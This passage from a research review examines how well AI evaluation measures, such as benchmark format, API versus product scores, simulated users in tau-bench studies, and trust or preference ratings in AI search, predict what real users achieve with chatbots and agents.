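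In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued that the test format caused such failures, rather than the models' capability. On the researchers' own set of cases, five models scored 6.4 points higher when they received ordinary patient messages and could reply freely. On an asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could write a reply.

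In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four formats. They then repeated the test with the original 60 cases and got a more complicated result.

| Patient's message and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Too little care, 4 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
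| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free text in a patient's style did slightly worse than the original prompt, and requiring the model to answer with a letter improved the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural messages restore the models' performance, and added the word "only" to their title. They acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

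Their criticism of the 52% figure is better supported. The figure comes from 16 versions each of four case descriptions, which cover two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 failures involved asthma. In the new free-text tests with patient-style messages, every answer to an emergency case that counted as a failure had advised seeing a doctor within 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to an emergency department if a test result was high or if they could not do the test. The judges had to turn this advice into a single letter. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

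A model can have several model-alone scores for the same cases, which makes it harder to say whether its score predicts what users achieve. These scores also leave out the patient's decision. A physician may consider conditional advice safe, but a patient without a glucose meter might read it and wait until morning. Neither triage test included users, so neither can show how often this would happen. In the medical trial, participants and models chose from the same five courses of action, so the gap between their results is unlikely to be due to a difference in the available answers.

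### Scores from the API and from the product

Most benchmarks test a model through its API, while the public uses a website or app with its own hidden instructions and settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the APIs and the websites, using software to operate the websites. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 points lower on the websites. Copying the products' likely instructions into the API did not close this gap. The researchers could not confirm that the companies ran the same model in both places, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

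The seven systems also ranked differently through the API than on their websites. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 across benchmarks. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. As in ChatBench, large leads predicted the order of the systems much more reliably than small ones.

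An average loss of 3.4 points is small compared with the gaps in the medical trial, and it occurs before any user has misread anything. This loss also limits what even user studies can show: Bean and colleagues connected participants to the models through an API, so their results may not transfer exactly to the products people use at home.

### When people gain from a model

The medical trial's control group did well partly because the illnesses were common and easy to look up. Language models may help people more when they know little about the subject and a search engine is not much help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biology expertise difficult tasks and plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models and others only the internet. Those with models did better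 on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and their overall accuracy was over 17%, against about 5% for the others. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.5.

The novices with models still often did worse than the models alone. They beat the best model on one general exam, by 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found its questions online. The results for most of the written questions also came from only ten people, so one unusually good or careless participant could have changed them considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices lost points by relying on the models too little.

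Experts can also benefit from a model's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help, though some of the improvement may come from seeing the same cases twice. When the model's advice came with a source that supported it, physicians more often corrected a wrong first answer after good advice (relative AI reliance rose from 34% to 77%), but they less often kept a right answer despite bad advice (relative self-reliance fell from 92% to 35%). Two models with equal accuracy could therefore affect their users quite differently if only one of them cites sources.

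*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots like today's.

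If this pattern still holds, a model-alone score will increasingly overstate what users achieve as models outperform people on more tasks. The gap would be smaller if people learned when to accept an answer unchanged, but the physicians' results show that they can easily end up accepting wrong answers too.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has published a repeat of the medical trial with 2026 models. The closest study is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which randomly assigned 6,360 people to use DeepSeek or a search engine. Each person answered one of 48 medical cases before and after using the tool. The trial register lists the study as completed but gives no results, and the two DeepSeek models it used date from around the beginning of 2025.

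The Chinese trial has almost five times as many scenarios as the British one and a first answer from every participant. But its exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The cutoff for finishing too quickly is six minutes in the DeepSeek group and three minutes in the search group. Someone who hastily copies DeepSeek's first reply would be excluded, while an equally hasty searcher might not be.

Testing whether better model scores lead to better results for users requires at least ten models, from weak to current, with random assignment and the same large set of cases for all of them. A repeat with one new model would not be enough, even if it were done well. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.9 between model-alone and user-with-model scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. Three models are too few for a useful estimate. Collecting 600 responses for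 each of ten models would cost around £7,000 in payments to participants, based on the medical trial's rate of pay and most people completing two cases each.

The researchers should test each model alone in both free text and multiple choice, include a control group that uses ordinary search, and give some participants a chatbot that has already read the complete case. If the participants with that chatbot did as well as the model alone, missing information would be the main problem, and chatbots that ask better questions could largely solve it. If they still chose the wrong care, developers would have to change how chatbots present their answers.

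## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Researchers who test chatbots with real users need new participants each time a new chatbot comes out. If a language model could play the users, researchers could test each new chatbot overnight, as they do with benchmarks, and still test it in conversation.

### The case for simulation

People learn and tire as they take part, so researchers cannot repeat a user study exactly. A simulated user starts afresh each time, which Balog and Zhai argue makes experiments repeatable and gives researchers more control. For example, a researcher can see what happens when the simulated user is more patient but everything else stays the same. Researchers cannot answer such questions from logs of real use, because the logs only cover the version of the system that was running at the time. Schaer, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Second SIGIR Workshop on Simulations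 for Information Access (Sim4IA 2025)*, add that simulation can help when real users are unavailable or involving them would be unethical.

In *IIRSim Studio*, Zerhoudi, Roegiest and Granitzer (2026) describe a tool that saves a simulation's code, settings and random seeds so that others can rerun it. However, they cannot guarantee the same results if the simulated user runs on a company's remote model, which may reply differently the next time.

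Balog and Zhai also argue that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. They count fixed test collections as a crude form of simulation, and these are imperfect too. For instance, measuring precision in the first ten results in effect assumes a user who reads exactly ten results and never rewords the query. The relevance judgements in almost all collections are also incomplete, yet research suggests that this rarely changes which system does better. A simulator that made the same mistakes with every system could likewise rank the systems correctly.

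This defence applies only to comparisons. An airline that wants to know how many customers its agent will fail needs an accurate success rate.

### How a simulated customer works

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* reproduces the instructions for one retail customer, Yusuf Rossi. He knows his postcode and his order number. His goal is to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. His persona is a single sentence, which describes him as detail-oriented and keen to settle everything in one go.

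A language model receives these instructions and plays Rossi. The agent cannot see them, but it has the shop's policies and can look up and change orders in a database. The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer considers the task finished and sends a stop marker. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies included whatever information the customer had to obtain.

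The model playing Rossi sees the full script whenever it writes a message. A real customer might ask for clicky switches but forget to mention the backlight. If the agent then ordered a keyboard without a backlight, the run would count as a failure, even though the agent had done what the customer asked.

### 31 simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such differences matter. First, 451 people from the United States played the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customers in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

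The simulated customers were wordier and more polite. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach, such as offering an email address instead | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to disclose more at once. In a task where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the person answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences and needed three.

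People pushed back more bluntly when something went wrong. After an agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, apologised, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to one of them anyway. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations. Their counts of angry or accusing words cover all of a customer's messages, so they don't measure how people respond to a particular error.

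The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 judged to have good role-playing and thoughtful survey answers. This screening made the sample less likely to include careless customers, who probably cause more failures.

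The agent did worse than the human baseline with all four simulators that developers had specially trained to imitate users or people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. These simulators also scored fairly low for overall resemblance to people, so a low success rate is not evidence that a simulator is realistic.

Participants rated the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, and its overall score was about 0.7 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. It also rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did, but rated task success slightly lower.

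Participants also often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic score, and τ-bench does have known errors in its tasks and scoring. But customers cannot see the database, so they may report success even if the agent exchanged the wrong item.

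### Sounding human and predicting success

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

A simulator can score low on the index and still produce success rates close to those with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 and was among the least human in style. Yet when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8 percentage points. Rates for separate groups of participants differed from each other by about as much. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems much more like people did, but the agent's success rates with it were off by 17 points.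 With 31 simulators tested, one may match people's success rates partly by luck, so the match needs confirming on new tasks. Still, an evaluator who only needs success rates should not choose a simulator by how human it sounds.

### Different simulators and different people

Changing the simulator can shift an agent's score as much as upgrading the agent might. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

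To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the success rate was 45.2%. The differences were larger for some groups of tasks and went in both directions. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs succeeded 39.0% of the time.

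Some of this pattern is probably due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks may have been rated "hardest" by chance and would have had higher success rates in a repeat with the same simulator. When the researchers reran the simulation with a request to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty groups are less prone to this problem because they average results over all their simulators.

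The differences between groups of people do not depend on how the researchers sorted the tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because race and dialect coincided in the sample, they could not separate the effects of the two. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A benchmark with one generic simulated customer would miss these differences.

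The next table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited outside the United States. The simulator's error is the gap between its success rate and people's, averaged across the difficulty levels. The last two columns show how this error changed when the researchers asked the simulated customer to be less polite, and when they gave it a name and city from the participants' country.

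| Group | Success with people | Simulator's error (points) | Less polite | Name and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | −5.0 | not tested |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | −2.6 | not tested |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Telling the model where the customer lived helped for India but hurt for Kenya, so it is not a dependable fix. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because there were only about 40 people per group and three tasks per difficulty level.

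Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, they blamed the user. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out requests, when the agent may need to get better at noticing that a customer has left something out.

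### Simulated patients

In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with a language model. It read a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with under 34.5% for real participants and about 95% for the chatbots alone. The simulation therefore reproduced roughly half of the drop in accuracy that occurs when real people use the chatbots to name a condition. It reproduced none of the drop in choosing a course of action, since the simulated patients were right 57.3% of the time and the chatbots alone 56.3%.

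The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A researcher learns little more from ten such runs than from one, so a larger simulation would look more precise without being more informative. The runs probably agree because the model picks out the same symptoms from the same text each time, while people differ in what they notice and mention.

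The simulation also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble. Across scenarios, simulated and human success rates were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing courses of action. In the latter case, where simulated patients did 10 points better, real participants did 2 to 3 points better, and the relationship was clearly distinguishable from zero only for GPT-4o. Ten scenarios are few for such an estimate, but a simulation meant to replace human participants in safety testing should have done better.

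### Training a simulator on real conversations

The simulated patients and most of the simulated customers were general-purpose models given only instructions. Chang and colleagues tested whether training a model on the conversations in ChatBench could make it behave more like users. Their simulator, built on GPT-4o, gets an exam question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or, if it determines that the question has been answered, stops and gives the letter of its answer.

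The researchers trained the simulator on people's conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' success across questions from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. The untrained simulator had made fewer mistakes than people did, and training brought its range of scores closer to theirs.

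A simulator is only worth running if it predicts users' success better than a simpler test does. On the same questions, the chatbot's own free-text score correlated with users' success at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The untrained simulator predicted less well than this score, while the trained one predicted clearly better for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama. The test questions were new, but the chatbots, subjects and type of participant were the same as in training. The experiment therefore did not test the simulator on a new chatbot, which is how an evaluator would want to use it.

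Training can also make simulation much cheaper. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a small model that costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A valid conversation must cover the task and sound natural. Only 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, but no other simulator exceeded 27.8%.

### Making simulated users less cooperative

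Telling an overly helpful simulator to be difficult can make its results less like those of real users. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the average error in its success rates, compared with people's, rose from 18 points to 29.

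*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the handwritten instructions with an automated search. A program generates ten personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and the search selects for versions whose personas resemble real customers and cover more of their variety. The measure of resemblance uses 19 features, such as message length and how often the customer asks for clarification.

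Sixteen people read a sample of conversations and judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time for the new personas, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. This is impressive, but it only shows that the messages look human. The earlier results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that this may reveal little about success rates.

The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new personas and another only on conversations with the standard simulator. Then 36 people used both agents in a total of 239 chats. The agent trained with the personas succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, compared with 29.5% for the other. The paper describes this as a 23% improvement, but that figure is relative, and the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance with roughly 120 chats per agent. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. This suggests difficult simulated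 customers may be useful for training agents even if they predict real success rates poorly.

### Checking the simulator

Researchers check simulated search queries in two main ways, according to *Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026). One is to test whether the queries resemble real ones, either in wording or to a human judge. The other is to test whether they lead to the same outcome, such as retrieving the same pages or ranking search systems in the same order. Kruff and colleagues computed both kinds of measure on four datasets. Query similarity had an average correlation of only 0.41 with overlap in the pages retrieved, so they recommend using both kinds. Standard performance scores such as precision and recall were so closely correlated (0.77) that reporting several adds little.

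Even a broad set of checks can miss a serious fault in a simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered simulated users to give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three test suites they tried detected it. The argument that an imperfect simulator can still rank systems correctly assumes that the simulator treats them all alike, so it fails when a simulator has this kind of fault.

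All these checks except the favouritism test need data from real users, which simulation was supposed to replace. Researchers cannot know whether a simulator is any good for a task without such data, but they may not need a simulator if they already have plenty.

The best reply is that researchers can pay to recruit people once and use the resulting data many times. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* relies on the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) checks a new simulator's ratings against SimulatorArena, an existing set of 909 conversations in which people rated AI assistants for tutoring or writing.

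But the conversations record how people responded to a particular agent. A new agent that asks more questions will get different answers, and old transcripts cannot show what those answers would be. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the simulators ranked in much the same order by how closely they resembled people. They had no new human conversations with that agent, so the test does not show that people would have behaved the same way. Researchers must also train and test simulators on separate conversations, or a simulator may score well by copying the people it is tested against.

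The case for simulated users is strongest when the goal is to choose between systems. SimulatorArena covers 18 assistants, so researchers can check whether simulated users rate them as people do. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators given a profile of the user matched people's ratings more closely, but add that findings from chat may not carry over to agents. The two τ-bench studies each gave people only one agent, so they could show that simulated success rates were wrong, but not whether simulation would still pick the better of two agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. Confirming a difference as large as 64% versus 78% would take about 160 human conversations per agent. The number rises quickly for smaller differences, so simulation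 saves less work.

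## Do trust and satisfaction track correct answers in AI search?

People can rate an answer or vote for one in a few seconds, and researchers don't need to know the correct answer to collect these opinions. Ratings and votes are therefore much easier to collect than people's decisions scored against an answer key. Many product teams treat them as the measure of quality, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by how often people prefer their answers.

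The best argument for having users judge answers is that only the person who asked the question knows what they wanted, and a correct answer can still be useless to them. Critics reply that people ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they can't see the errors that matter most. Someone who asks for a quiet restaurant can judge the suggestions fairly well, but someone who asks how much of a medicine to give a child can't tell whether the dose is right.

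Trust and satisfaction ratings could be used to measure correctness if people rated right answers well above wrong ones, and if the features that raised ratings also made people more accurate. Researchers have tested both conditions, and the results depend heavily on how easily people can check an answer.

### What preference votes reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on AI search tools. Visitors to its website typed their own question, read answers from two unnamed tools side by side, and could vote for the answer they preferred. Over seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries used the site, which offered 13 models.

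The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tool a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. They added features of the answers, such as length:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (feature of A − feature of B)

A positive β means that voters tended to favour answers with more of the feature. The β was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two tools were equally strong, a lead of one unit on the researchers' rescaled citation measure would raise a tool's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

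Voters could have good reasons to prefer more citations, so Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) about as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. A tool that cites many irrelevant pages may also have read more widely and written a better answer. Errors by the model that checked the citations would also make the two coefficients look more alike, because it would have counted some supporting citations as irrelevant and some irrelevant ones as supporting.

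Votes do reflect facts to some extent. In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, into a general chat arena and hid the citations. Overall, voters had no significant preference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 against and 245 ties. On questions that asked for a fact, however, they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Because the citations were hidden, something in the text must have persuaded them. Miroyan and colleagues point to its precise dates, names and figures, though incorrect details can look just as precise.

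Only 19.3% of the questions on the site asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, which often have no single correct answer, and a vote may be the best available measure. Even for these questions, votes are noisy. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

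### What links do to trust

Two competing answers differ in many ways besides their citations, so Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same to isolate the effect of links. Their preregistered experiment had 4,927 participants, recruited to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. However, only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. Each participant read nine answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results.

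The researchers randomly assigned what appeared with the text. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and said whether they would share it with a friend. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged it with the other four. The table shows differences from a group that saw the AI answer with nothing added.

| What changed | Trust | Willingness to share |
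|---|---|---|
| Added links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighted claims by certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explained how the tool works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Showed how many users found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Presented it as ordinary search, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Explanations and user feedback each had two small effects that could easily be due to chance. But trust was 0.21 points lower when the feedback was negative (few users had supposedly found the answer helpful) than when it was positive (most had).

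Li and Aral also report that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results, but their evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis treats the nine ratings from each person as independent, which overstates certainty. As a check, they randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. This gave a p-value of 0.27 for the trust gap between AI and ordinary search and 0.03 for the effect of links on trust, so the evidence for the effect of links is stronger.

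In three of the answers that each participant in the links group read, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants trusted these answers only 0.02 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid.

The text stayed the same and the other links still worked, so the experiment shows only that people fail to notice a bad link, not that links make people believe false answers. They probably miss it because they seldom open any links. Each page had six statements to rate, and participants clicked about eight times per page. Adding links raised this by only 0.33 clicks, which suggests that people opened at most about one link for every three answers.

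### Whether people notice errors

Trusting a link without opening it would do little harm if people could recognise a wrong answer by reading it. To test this, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to each rate the accuracy of nine answers to everyday questions. Three answers were right, three contained a small error and three a large one. One right answer said that swallowed gum passes through the body. The version with a small error added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the version with a large error said that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

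One group saw only the answers. Another also saw Google's top three results for the question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Answer only | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of right answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with small errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
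| Accuracy of answers with large errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| The model overall | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

People who saw only the answers rated correct ones highest, but only 0.32 points above answers with small errors. The gap was 0.62 points for people who were also given search results and 0.74 for people who searched for themselves. Even the people who searched rated answers with small errors above the middle of the scale on average. They were also somewhat more confident in their ratings, including their ratings of answers with large errors. The group given search results was the least confident in rating those answers.

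The bottom row shows that people liked the model less when they had search results, even though the results made them better judges of its answers. Their lower opinion was better informed, since two thirds of the answers were false. A product team that judged the quality of these three versions by satisfaction alone would have removed the search results.

Nahar and colleagues asked participants to look for inaccuracy, and everyone in the search group had to search. In ordinary use, people decide for themselves whether to check. Yazan and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and let participants decide whether to check them. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source.

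Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such pages. There was no detectable difference in how often people looked elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong and when it was right.

Yazan and colleagues also found no detectable relationship between opening more web pages and accuracy, which seems to contradict Nahar and colleagues. One reason may be that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, whereas about 91% of the search results in Nahar and colleagues' experiment contained a correct answer. Another is that Yazan and colleagues did not assign people to search. If people searched more when they were unsure, the difficulty they were having could have hidden any benefit from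 searching.

Searching can also mislead people when the results are poor. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online raised the probability of rating false or misleading news articles as true by 18–22%. The usefulness of a "check the web" button therefore depends on the quality of the pages it leads to.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools as an alternative way to verify answers. Their further analysis gives little support to this advice, because individual participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. People who use several AI tools may already be more accurate, in which case telling others to use a second chatbot would not help them.

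The experiment's warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (p = 0.030), and their odds of agreeing with a right answer were almost twice as high (p = 0.057). The warm style may therefore have increased agreement in general, and not especially with wrong answers, as the researchers suggest. It did not significantly change how many questions people got right. Participants seldom mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions, so asking them about it would probably not have revealed this effect.

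### When more trust helps

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how much they trust chatbots in general. A person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all the questions, trust made no significant difference. The researchers measured trust after the task, so people's experience with the chatbot may have affected the trust they reported, but the pattern is what one would expect if trusting people accept more of what they read.

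Suppose that a feature such as a row of links makes an extra share d of users accept whatever a tool tells them. The tool is right on a share s of questions, and these users would otherwise have been right on a share p. When the tool is right, the feature helps those who would have been wrong. When it is wrong, the feature misleads those who would have been right. If p is the same in both cases, then

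change in users' accuracy = d × [s × (1 − p) − (1 − s) × p] = d × (s − p)

The same increase in trust can raise or lower users' accuracy, depending on how often the tool is right. For example, a feature might make an extra 10% of users accept the tool's answer, when those users would be right 60% of the time without the tool. Accuracy across all users then rises by 3 percentage points if the tool is right 90% of the time, but falls by 1 point if it is right half the time.

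This supports product teams more than their critics usually admit. Even if people trust a tool's wrong answers as much as its right ones, trusting it helps them on average when the tool is more accurate than they are, and tools are improving. But the same rise in trust would do harm with a worse tool or more knowledgeable users, so a rise in trust cannot by itself count as an improvement. The average can also improve while the most dangerous mistakes become more common. For example, a feature that helps a thousand people with trivia and persuades one person to ignore a stroke would score well under this formula.

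### Learning from AI answers

Someone who accepts a correct answer may still learn little from it. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun compare what people learn from AI summaries and from ordinary web search, across seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They argue that people who get a summary have less reason to find and combine sources themselves, so their knowledge stays shallower even when the core facts are the same.

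Participants reported shallower knowledge after using AI summaries. They then wrote advice on the topic for someone else, which let the researchers measure how well people could use what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators rated such advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice written after AI searches less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

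The evidence is more limited than Melumad's claim, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, that AI summaries are less educational "in virtually all the ways that matter". Participants' self-reports and evaluators' ratings of their advice are both opinions, and neither can replace a test with an answer key. The votes in Search Arena suggest that readers may reward longer text whether or not it is more accurate. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* also notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with a real garden to plant or a real debt to manage might put more effort into either kind of search.

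Combining a chatbot with a search engine may work better than an AI summary alone. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people who had both learned more, as measured immediately after the task, though they interacted with fewer search results. Many used the chatbot to avoid searching and to get easy-to-understand explanations. This does not contradict Melumad and Yun, because the tools and measures were different. A clear explanation may help people do well on an immediate test, while writing advice requires them to select and organise what they know. Neither measure shows what people will remember weeks later.

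Self-reports can even contradict test scores. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported higher engagement with the material than a control group that studied in traditional ways, but did worse on a test.

### Warnings, sources and prompts to think

A simple way to reduce misplaced trust is for the tool to express uncertainty. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more often right. Participants could also use the web, and looking things up improved their accuracy. But people with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it, according to a summary of the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The models have changed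 a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence about whether people would do better without AI today.

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment on factual questions, explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. This is compatible with Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust, because a link can make an answer look more reliable to people who don't open it and expose the error to those who do. Whether sources help depends on what they contain, however. The physicians who received bad advice with a source that supported it became less likely to keep their own correct answer.

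Highlighting is the clearest example of how the choice of measure can change a design decision. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange marked claims for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and green marked claims with similar content elsewhere. Highlighting lowered trust, and answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. The feature failed if judged by trust alone, but in the car study, highlighting doubtful measurements in red doubled the share of people who chose correctly. Li and Aral did not measure whether participants reached better conclusions, so the lower trust may have been appropriate.

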